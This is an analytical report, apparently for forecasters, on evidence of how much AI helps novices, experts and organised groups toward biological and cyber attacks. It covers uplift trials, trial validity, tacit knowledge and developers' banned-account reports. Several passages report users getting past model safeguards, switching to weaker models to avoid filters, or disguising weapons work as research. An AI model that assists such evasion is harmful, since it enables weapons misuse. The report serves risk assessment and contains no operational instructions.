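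Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25% and experts 33%. These comparisons favor the novices, because the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The scores show that a beginner with AI and extra time can outscore an unaided expert on written questions, but they don't measure how far ahead an expert with AI would be.

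The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, almost twice the score of novices with AI, so many participants would have done better by copying its answers. A model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of uplift for a novice, even on a written test, because people don't always ask for the right help or recognise it when they get it.

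The results on the written questions are better evidence about the questions than about people, because only ten participants answered them, though each answered many. A different ten might have used the models better or worse. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, so the safeguards apparently weren't much of an obstacle.

### Who counted as a novice?

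The three trials use the same word for different people.

| | Active Site | Los Alamos | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rule | At most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience | No wet-lab experience | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields | 10 laboratory employees | 10 mostly from outside science, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds |
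| Work | Five laboratory tasks | One three-day laboratory task | Written and coding problems |
| Longest time allowed | 156 hours | Two attempts at the task | 13 hours for one problem |
| AI | Leading models of mid-2025 | ChatGPT o1 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Result | No clear gain on the full sequence | Too small to tell | Large gain |

Subject to local rules, a biology undergraduate who had never grown cells or an English graduate could have joined any of these trials. But the people who took part were different, and a forecaster who writes "novices" without stating an entry rule could mean either group.

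The two larger trials used several of the same models, so better AI doesn't explain why one found a large gain and the other didn't. In the cloning task, many people with AI still chose the wrong pieces of DNA, even though that work is done on a computer. This complicates the explanation that AI helps novices think but not work with their hands. A test question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, whereas participants in the laboratory first had to realise that they faced a question and then give the model the right details.

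The participants' backgrounds might also explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture. However, 84% of their participants scored ten or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so they were mostly comparing complete beginners with people who had slightly more experience.

All three trials used models released by August 2025. Anthropic has since judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon.

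### Plans for acquiring a weapon

In some trials, participants write a plan for a harmful project but don't carry it out. Anthropic has given people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a survey of what AI developers had disclosed by July of that year, lists groups of eight to ten people for one such trial. The trial used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

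Zhang and colleagues describe these as novice trials and the uplift as notable. The uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections. In an earlier round, with a weaker model, even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have led to failure. Higher scores show that AI improved the plans, but a single fatal mistake would still make a plan fail.

Anthropic found the participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, two companies that recruit contractors for AI developers. This doesn't establish what the participants knew, so a resolver would need their qualifications before counting the result for or against a question about novices. The survey lists no comparable trial from the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI, whose published trial was by then more than a year old.

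### Students and experts in 2024

OpenAI's early 2024 trial had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and everyone worked on parts of a biological threat scenario. Graders marked the answers out of ten.

| Gain with GPT-4, points out of ten | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

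The experts' gains were twice the students' for completeness and three and a half times the students' for accuracy. Neither group's gain was statistically significant, so the difference between the groups is even less certain. This is the only trial described here that reports separate gains for students and experts on the same kind of work. It offers some support for the idea that people need training to use AI well, and it doesn't support the common assumption that the least trained always gain most.

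The figures are absolute differences, so students who started low could still have gained proportionally more. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and users would need to do less checking if a model rarely made mistakes.

RAND's red-team study, from the same period, put 36 people into small teams and asked them to plan a biological attack. Teams with one AI model scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with another model scored slightly higher. Neither difference was significant, and all the plans had flaws that made success very unlikely. The models were ordinary public versions, so refusals hindered the teams. Team members shared a plan, so there were far fewer plans to compare than participants. The teams also mixed people with different backgrounds, so the study can't show whether experts or novices gained more.

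### PhD-level biologists with newer models

Anthropic has since run planning trials with PhD-level biologists. In its late-2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet when they planned how to reconstruct a virus. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reports average scores of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of 1.73.

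Control groups vary from trial to trial, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was less helpful than Opus 4.5. If the internet group in the Mythos Preview trial had scored 0.32 instead of 0.37, the ratio would have been 2.0. The answer to a forecasting question with a threshold of "twofold uplift" could therefore depend on which few biologists happened to join the control group.

Trials can also show higher scores without any successes. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card's safety evaluations, reports that the biologists' protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Biologists with the model scored far higher than those without it, but nobody produced a complete protocol, so the success rate was zero if success means a plan that could work. Results like these would give opposite answers to a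 question about "a twofold improvement in expert performance" and one about "experts able to produce a workable protocol".

A modest fall in the number of critical failures could still greatly raise the chance that a protocol works. Suppose that critical failures occur independently and at random, and that a protocol works only if it has none. With an average of 6.6 failures, about one protocol in 740 would work. With an average of 4.3, about one in 74 would, a tenfold rise that a small trial would almost certainly miss. Real failures are not independent, because a careful person avoids many of them at once, but the calculation shows how the chance of success can rise quickly and still be close to zero.

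These trials were small. The Mythos Preview trials had 33 participants, some with AI and some without. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The small numbers may explain why biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those with the older Opus 4.5.

In a separate Mythos Preview trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. This is the stricter of the two tests, because an expert's good plan isn't evidence of uplift if the expert could have written it without AI.

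According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic based its later decision on Mythos 5.1 mostly on what experts and non-experts found when they tried to misuse the model. The experts estimated uplift on a scale from 0 to 4 without a control group, so their ratings aren't interchangeable with trial results.

### What nobody has tested

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained scientists with laboratory work. A review in May found none, and neither of the laboratory trials with novices has a counterpart for people with PhDs. Active Site says its method could extend to PhD students.

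Planning trials can't fill this gap, because they might be wrong in either direction. A scientist at the bench would find and fix some of a plan's mistakes, so a written protocol with four critical failures might be a few weeks from working. But a flawless protocol can still fail because of contamination or poor technique, which a grader can't see on paper.

A laboratory trial with scientists would be expensive. If AI raised their success rate from 20% to 40%, as Righetti guesses for PhDs making a virus, a trial would need about 90 scientists in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. All of them would have to leave their own work for weeks. The researchers would also need a safe task that most PhDs fail, since a routine one would leave AI little to improve.

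Existing trials match organised groups less closely. RAND's teams worked together on a plan, but none had premises, a budget of millions or years to recover from mistakes. No trial has covered state programs. A government could compare two of its own weapons teams, but it would be very unlikely to publish the result.

The table sets out the evidence by population. All of these trials concern biology, so it has no bearing on chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

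| Population | Questions and plans on a computer | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Large gain on test questions, from about 5% to over 17% accuracy. Better plans for acquiring a weapon, though the planners' training is unclear | No clear gain on the full sequence (4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without). Probably a modest gain on single tasks. A ten-person pilot leaned the same way |
| Students with some biology | Small gain in 2024, not significant | No separate result |
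| PhD-level scientists | Larger gain than students in 2024, not significant. Scores 1.97 and 1.73 times as high with newer models, but no complete protocol | No trial found |
| Small teams of mixed training | No significant gain in 2024 | No trial found |
| Established terrorist groups | No trial found | No trial found |
| State programs | No trial found | No trial found |

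## How well do study participants stand in for real attackers?

A trial has internal validity if it correctly measures AI's effect on its participants, and external validity if that effect carries over to other people, places and tasks. A trial with internal but not external validity can mislead a forecaster about attackers.

The Active Site trial has good internal validity, because AI access was randomly assigned and the scorers didn't know who had it. The usual worry is that people in the control group will secretly use a chatbot. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using one, and Hong and colleagues found that excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

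External validity is harder to establish. Attackers are "not directly recruitable", as Paskov and colleagues put it, so researchers study students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers. Of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, seven aimed to assess misuse by an attacker. Across all 16, researchers mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches. Making a trial more realistic can also make it less reliable, since people who work for months in ordinary surroundings have more chances to break the trial's rules.

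### Reweighting a trial result

Suppose 20% of a trial's participants are persistent and AI raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, while everyone else gains nothing. The average gain in the trial is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If 80% of attackers are persistent, their average gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, four times the trial's result, even though that result is correct for its participants.

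With more than two types of people, the sum is:

average gain among attackers = Σ q(k) × d(k)

Here q(k) is the share of attackers who are of type *k*, and d(k) is the gain among participants of that type. To get a ratio instead, a forecaster has to reweight the success rates with and without AI separately, then divide one by the other.

The calculation assumes that a persistent attacker gains as much from AI as a persistent participant. This could be wrong if the attacker is working in secret with poor equipment. The calculation also requires the share of attackers who are persistent, which nobody has measured. Researchers should classify participants as persistent or not before giving them AI. If they instead count everyone who finishes as persistent, and AI keeps some people from quitting, those who finish with AI won't be comparable to those who finish without it.

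The Active Site results allow a rough check on how much persistence matters. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rate at cell culture was 17 points higher with AI than without. Among the 25 who attended fewer sessions, two people in each group succeeded, so AI made no visible difference. If every attacker were as persistent as the regular attenders, reweighting would raise the estimate only from about 14 points, the figure for all participants, to 17, because 84% of participants were regular attenders.

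Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise. In a trial of 150 people where 20% are persistent, each group has only about 15 persistent people. If roughly a fifth of each group succeeds, the margin of error on the trial's average gain is about 13 percentage points either way. Reweighting to 80% persistent widens it to about 23 points, because the estimate then depends mostly on the 30 persistent people.

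The method fails when no participant resembles the attacker. In the example, each persistent participant counts four times (80% divided by 20%) to represent the attackers. If the trial had no persistent participants, there would be no measured gain to multiply. No published trial includes anyone who has spent three years in a hidden laboratory, so a forecast for such a person must rely on theory or past cases.

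### How participants differ from attackers

The table lists the main mismatches between participants in the Active Site trial and real attackers, with the likely direction of the error each one causes. A mismatch can distort the success rates without distorting uplift if it affects people with and without AI equally.

| In the trial | Real attackers | Success rates in the trial | Uplift in the trial, in points |
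|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | Unpaid, some strongly committed | Too low for the most committed, perhaps too high for the rest | Too low if AI keeps people from giving up |
| Individuals | Sometimes teams | Too low for teams | Unclear |
| Eight weeks, part-time | Up to several years | Too low for those who persist | Unclear |
| Supplied laboratory | Often improvised and secret | Too high | Probably too high |
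| No asking other people | Some can ask | Too low for those who can | Probably too high |
| Four hours of training in AI | Possibly months of practice | Too low with AI | Too low |
| Models without safety filters | Often filtered models | Too high with AI | Too high for users who can't avoid the filters |

Volunteers earned an hourly wage and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. An attacker may care far more about succeeding, but Righetti's drop-out estimates suggest that most people who start an attack quit more readily than paid volunteers. AI might keep some attackers going by getting them past early obstacles, and participants with AI did get further through the steps. But a trial that pays everyone to stay can't measure how many people AI would have kept from quitting.

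Working in teams raises the baseline. Five people picked at random from the trial's internet group would have a 29% chance of covering all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% for an individual. Five people from the AI group would have a 36% chance, compared with 5.2%. These team figures assume that a team covers a task if at least one member can do it, and that success at one task is unrelated to success at another. The estimated effect of AI therefore changes from slightly negative for individuals to seven points positive for teams, although chance could explain either figure. Real teams also have to coordinate, and may disagree or attract attention, so the team percentages are probably too high.

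The trial's 156 hours amount to about a month of full-time work, which is roughly the minimum effort Righetti requires before he counts someone as attempting an attack. Participants were also forbidden to study the subject at home. More time would raise success rates, but it could increase or reduce uplift, since people without AI might catch up.

The results look more alarming than they should because participants were given a laboratory with working equipment, a stock of materials and a service that returned DNA sequencing results within a day. Hong and colleagues did not test buying materials or setting up a laboratory, and say the results don't show that participants could do either. If, as Righetti assumes, 26% of capable people without PhDs would overcome the practical obstacles, a gain of 10 percentage points in the laboratory would shrink to 2.6 points outside it, unless AI also helps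 people overcome those obstacles.

Neither group could email, message or post questions on a forum, so people without AI couldn't turn to the most obvious substitute for a chatbot, a knowledgeable person. The trial may therefore overstate what AI adds for an attacker with helpful colleagues or a believable cover story, and it better represents one who is afraid to ask for help.

Skill with AI probably biases the result in the other direction. Over the eight weeks, participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. The trial offers little support for this so far. Participants' earlier experience with AI made no detectable difference to AI's effect on cell culture, the only task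 with enough successes to check. That test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it didn't cover people with far more practice than any participant had.

Because the trial's models ran without safety filters, its results apply most directly to an attacker who can get around the safeguards or has an equally capable model without them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a trial design that can separate a model's ability from its restrictions. Experts and novices were randomly assigned to answer questions about biological threats with the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a research version that didn't refuse. The difference in results between the two versions estimates how much refusals hold people back. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer tasks despite the models' safeguards, so filters don't always hold people back much.

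Giving participants a laboratory and unfiltered models makes AI look more dangerous than it would be for a novice at home, while participants' inexperience with AI makes it look less dangerous. Nobody has measured most of these effects, so the errors can't simply be added up.

### Lessons from running the trial

In an essay for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial writes that we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects on biology. A trial measures a model's ability combined with participants' ability to use it. Many participants may be slow to learn, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. If so, a trial conducted soon after a model's release would underestimate what people can eventually do with the model.

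The co-author also warns in the essay that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, but still thinks it is informative about others, partly because AI models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. That is a reason to expect a model that is good at one kind of task to be good at another. It is much weaker evidence that results from novices apply to experts, who might make good use of an answer that a novice can't follow.

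Trials of expert teams working on new designs would be harder to run because such teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight. The co-author wants researchers to start pilot studies now.

Timing is another problem, because AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. The essay proposes a separate series of trials, run about every six months, to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

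Staffing was a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the essay gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions. The last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to develop.

### Can instructions replace experience?

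How well a trial with novices predicts what real attackers could do also depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. If weapons work requires a lot of it, most beginners will get stuck even with an AI that explains things well.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on this idea for reassurance. Their main example is the Norwegian far-right terrorist Anders Breivik, who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb despite having no formal scientific training. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, he relied heavily on online sources and repeatedly had to deal with problems his instructions didn't cover. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures for handling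 animal viruses.

They use this case and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses to identify elements of technical success that words can convey. They then question three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judge the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

Breivik's case shows that difficult technical work doesn't always require formal training. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and we can't learn from it how many people tried something similar and failed. Because he worked in 2011 with persistence and the internet but no chatbot, his case is evidence about the baseline, not about how much AI adds. Explosives also don't have to be kept alive, so success in chemistry may not carry over to biology. Accurate guidance from a model helps only if a beginner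 can follow it, which the poliovirus test didn't measure.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley draws the opposite lesson from past weapons programs. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, staff there received extensive written instructions and samples but couldn't make the weapon until the original scientists came to work beside them. The process took five years, including three spent adapting the method to the new site. The staff were trained and had state support, so a lone beginner with an AI's instructions would presumably find it harder.

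She also argues that no individual can hold all the necessary knowledge, and that some of it belongs to a team that has worked together and is lost when the team separates. This knowledge is especially hard to build up in secret programs because hiding from the authorities interferes with learning. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel also notes that unwritten skills mattered in both state and non-state weapons programs. Her essay is about using AI to detect such programs, and she warns that AI can't evaluate these skills because it depends on information that people can record.

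The goal in the Soviet example was a weapon that could be produced at large scale, which is much more demanding than most of the goals in the novice trials. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, Stepnogorsk is good evidence about state programs and established groups that want a large arsenal, but weaker evidence about a lone attacker with a smaller goal.

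The kind of tacit knowledge that is missing also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that AI may do little for bodily skills such as handling a pipette, but could supply tips that nobody bothered to publish and combine knowledge from different fields. It calls this combined knowledge "communal", a word Ouagrham-Gormley uses for what a team learns by working together. An AI trained on published text could plausibly combine knowledge from different fields, but could not provide what a team learned and never wrote down.

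The Active Site trial partly supports each side. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that bad advice was behind many cloning failures, so hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. But participants didn't recognise that advice as bad, which is what Ouagrham-Gormley predicts for people without training.

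Brent and McKelvey's argument implies that novice trials underestimate what attackers can do, because the volunteers lack Breivik's motivation and time, while Ouagrham-Gormley's implies that the trials overestimate it, because they supply a laboratory and leave out scale-up, integration and secrecy. Brent and McKelvey's argument seems more relevant to a lone attacker who needs only a small amount of a known agent, though that attacker would still have to find a laboratory. For an organisation trying to build an arsenal, the historical record fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument better.

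Automation may eventually make hands-on skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and fixed broken equipment, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. A user may need less skill in such a laboratory, but a skilled person has to run it and might notice a suspicious request.

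### Designs that narrow the gap

The easiest improvement is to recruit participants by a stated level of experience. A resolver can learn much more from Active Site's limit of two weeks' relevant laboratory work than from the word "novice". Researchers could also test participants' AI skill beforehand and give each group a similar mix of skill levels. If a trial then reports results for each level of experience, forecasters can reweight them. This works only if each level has enough people, a condition few trials so far could have met.

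A completion bonus makes volunteers try harder, but if they only have to stay until the last day, it rewards attendance rather than success. Paying for a finished product rewards success but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Researchers could randomly offer some people in each group a much larger bonus. If AI helped those offered the larger bonus more, that would be evidence that ordinary trials underestimate its value to motivated people. Even a large bonus is an imperfect substitute for ideological motivation, and an ethics board would limit its size.

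Trials of teams have so far covered only planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. It had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift. RAND's later study added one. The main difficulty with team trials is size, because each team counts as one result. Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% takes about 90 results per group, so a trial with two groups and teams of five would need about 900 people. The teams would also need months together to develop the shared knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

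For experts, a crossover trial is more practical. Each expert does one task with AI and a different but equally difficult task without it, and half use AI first. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the differences in ability, which are large among experts. If ρ is the correlation between the same person's scores on the two tasks, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts could replace an ordinary trial with 100.

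The main weakness of a crossover trial is that people remember what they learned. Suppose AI adds 10 points to an expert's score, and half of that benefit remains when the AI is taken away. Experts who use AI first will show a gain of only five points, so the average gain across the trial will be 7.5 points instead of 10. Researchers can check for this by comparing experts who used AI first with those who used it second, but they would need more participants to do it well. Crossover trials suit planning and short laboratory tasks better than projects that take months, because few experts would agree to do a long project twice.

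## What does recorded misuse show about groups, states and criminals?

Researchers can't recruit terrorist groups for uplift trials, because the group would risk arrest and researchers who gave it an AI model and a realistic task would be helping it prepare an attack. States are unlikely to publish their own trials. Forecasters who want to know how AI affects these attackers therefore have to rely on AI developers' records of banned accounts, governments' attribution of attacks, and expert judgement.

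A developer can often read what a user asked its model to do, but it can't see what the same person does with a rival's model or a downloaded one. Governments can examine victims' computers and draw on secret intelligence, but they usually publish only their conclusions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* that it combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders can't check how much of a judgement depends on the classified intelligence.

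Attribution figures also depend on which attacks a government counts. The NCSC's chief executive said in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over a recent year. States have particular reasons to attack hospitals, power and water, so their share of all cyberattacks could be much lower. The figure doesn't show whether AI helped with any of the infrastructure attacks.

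### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

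The score has three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the user, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and automated classifiers |

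Guru and colleagues add the points for threat, vulnerability and impact instead of multiplying them, so that a user who builds working malware still gets a high score even with no known victim. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, the same as an account with 20 for each. They acknowledge that the total measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

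The total doesn't measure uplift either, because it has no baseline. An expert who asks Claude for a program she could have written herself might score as high as a beginner who could never have written it. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most technically sophisticated. That may be true, but establishing it would require an estimate of what each person could have done without AI.

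Guru and colleagues' main evidence is a weak correlation (0.28) between users' technical sophistication, which Claude graded from their prompts and tools, and the rest of their score. Differences in graded sophistication account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28²). Removing the grade from the score left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order.

Grading errors could partly explain why the correlation is weak. A beginner may look like an expert if AI wrote their tools, and an expert may look like a beginner if they type short, careless prompts. Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero. If only 60% of the variation in each measure reflected real differences between users, the true correlation would be 0.28 / 0.6, or about 0.47. Grading errors might also inflate the correlation if an impressive transcript earned a user higher scores for both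 skill and danger.

The number of techniques is also a poor sign of skill. The least-skilled users employed about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). How people used the AI was more informative. Two-thirds of the accounts used it to write malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

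### How a sample of banned accounts can mislead

Anthropic can ban only the people it catches, and the most skilled may be the hardest to catch. The invented numbers below show how this could affect the link between skill and risk. In this example, the company catches a tenth of skilled, high-risk attackers and half of all others.

| | All attackers | High risk | Caught | High risk among those caught |
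|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 120 (60%) | 52 | 12 (23%) |
| Unskilled | 800 | 160 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Skilled attackers are three times as likely as unskilled ones to be high-risk, but among those caught the difference almost disappears. An analyst who saw only the banned accounts would conclude that skill has little to do with risk. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's detection has this effect, so the correlation of 0.28 can't be applied to attackers in general.

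Better detection could also explain the rise from 33% to 56%, which in odds is a rise from about 0.5 to about 1.3. If Anthropic became two and a half times better at catching high- and medium-risk users, relative to low-risk ones, that alone could produce the whole rise, with no change in who was attacking or how. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also point to changes in what users asked for, such as an 8.9% rise in the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a breached network and an 8.6% fall in its use for phishing. These changes support their view that attackers were using AI later in their operations, but are modest compared with the rise in risk scores.

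The scores may also have risen because the models improved. Each score depends partly on how much the model could enable the harm, so the same request from the same person might have scored higher with a newer Claude.

Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts that had too little detail to match to techniques. This probably excluded people who asked Claude for one useful piece of code and did everything else by hand, as many experts might.

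### Spies, criminals and students

Risk scores contain little information about who the attackers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about individual operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. Four of the cyber cases involved very different people.

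| Attacker | What Anthropic reports about the people | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage | One operator is a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Separate operators with their own tools, including a French speaker | One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company |
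| Political hacker | One French speaker working alone | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Several operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |

The lone hacker had more targets than the suspected state operator. Anthropic says sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, and that intent is now the main difference between state-sponsored groups and smaller criminal ones.

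But the number of targets is a poor measure of the skill a campaign requires. The Russian operation targeted defence ministries, embassies and military drone makers, while the lone hacker targeted political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Breaking into a party's website is presumably easier than breaking into a defence ministry.

An attacker who works alone isn't necessarily a novice. Anthropic describes the lone hacker's tools but not their training. The two undergraduates were studying at a school of computing and communication engineering, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Neither would count as a novice if the word means someone without hands-on training in the field. These cases are good evidence that a few people can now do what used to take a larger team, but much weaker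 evidence that AI has turned untrained people into capable attackers.

The students are also hard to assign to a population. Their group collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, which suggests a state program. But Anthropic doesn't name a sponsor, and the group focused its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. A resolver could reasonably call them state contractors, freelance spies or students building a career.

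Anthropic tries to estimate uplift in these cases by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. One affiliate, for example, went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. But there is no comparable campaign by the same people without AI, so these estimates are the investigators' judgements rather than measurements.

Outside cyber operations, the recorded case that most resembles an organised group building weapons involves conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. AI therefore filled a gap in a team that had most of the other things it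 needed, which is how one would expect it to help an established group. Because the test failed, it is unclear how much difference AI made, and a case about guidance software is weak evidence about biology.

### The scientists in the biological cases

The five biological cases in the September report involve scientists whose work could help either medicine or weapons. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries.

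| Research | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread | A military research institute | Anthropic's filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible research institution | Study planning, data analysis and editing, by weaker models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
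| Compounds from animal venoms | A state-supported program with a medical goal | Helped build a collection of compounds and software to optimise them |
| Redesigned toxins | A national public research program | Helped with computer design and progress reports |

All these people are working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It argues that openly malicious attackers are often unsophisticated, because a capable attacker can present weapons work as ordinary research. It adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work, as was the case for many in the Soviet weapons program.

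This argument is reasonable, but it makes intent very hard to judge, because a careful weapons designer and an innocent virologist could leave the same transcript. So Anthropic looks at surrounding evidence, such as ties to a military institute or, in the toxin case, an instruction to keep the identity of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous too. Several of the scientists hid their location, but anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to do that to use it at all. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic treats the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using its models for work with possible military uses, not that a biological threat assisted by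 Claude is imminent.

Some news coverage made stronger claims. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, refers more carefully to research that could have led to such weapons. A forecasting question that resolves on credible media reports of AI-assisted weapons development might therefore resolve yes or no depending on which story the resolver read.

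The Associated Press also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who is uneasy that companies have to decide what is safe behaviour "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". His concern is about the companies' role, not the biology, but it also matters for forecasting, because a question that resolves on a developer's threat report depends on the same private judgement about conversations that outsiders can't read.

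### How these scientists differ from trial volunteers

Unlike the novices in Active Site's trial, scientists at a high-containment laboratory have years of training, colleagues to consult and money for equipment. They asked Claude to draft applications, plan studies and analyse data, while the novices needed to know how to keep cells alive. A trial that finds no clear gain for novices in the laboratory therefore provides almost no evidence about how much AI helps these scientists.

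The planning trials with PhD-level biologists come closer, though a working virologist can consult a department as well as the internet. Drafting a grant application in an hour could save weeks but might not change whether the research succeeds. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work.

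None of the five cases involves a novice, but this is weak evidence that novices aren't trying. Anthropic picked notable cases, and it designed its biological filters mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. If a novice gives up after a filter blocks the first request, there is little to put in a threat report.

Another difference is that several people may share an account, whereas each volunteer in a trial is one person. The poxvirus application came through a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Treating that account as one attacker would have combined a virologist with strangers who might have been using Claude for any purpose.

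### Why a task's skill grade isn't an attacker

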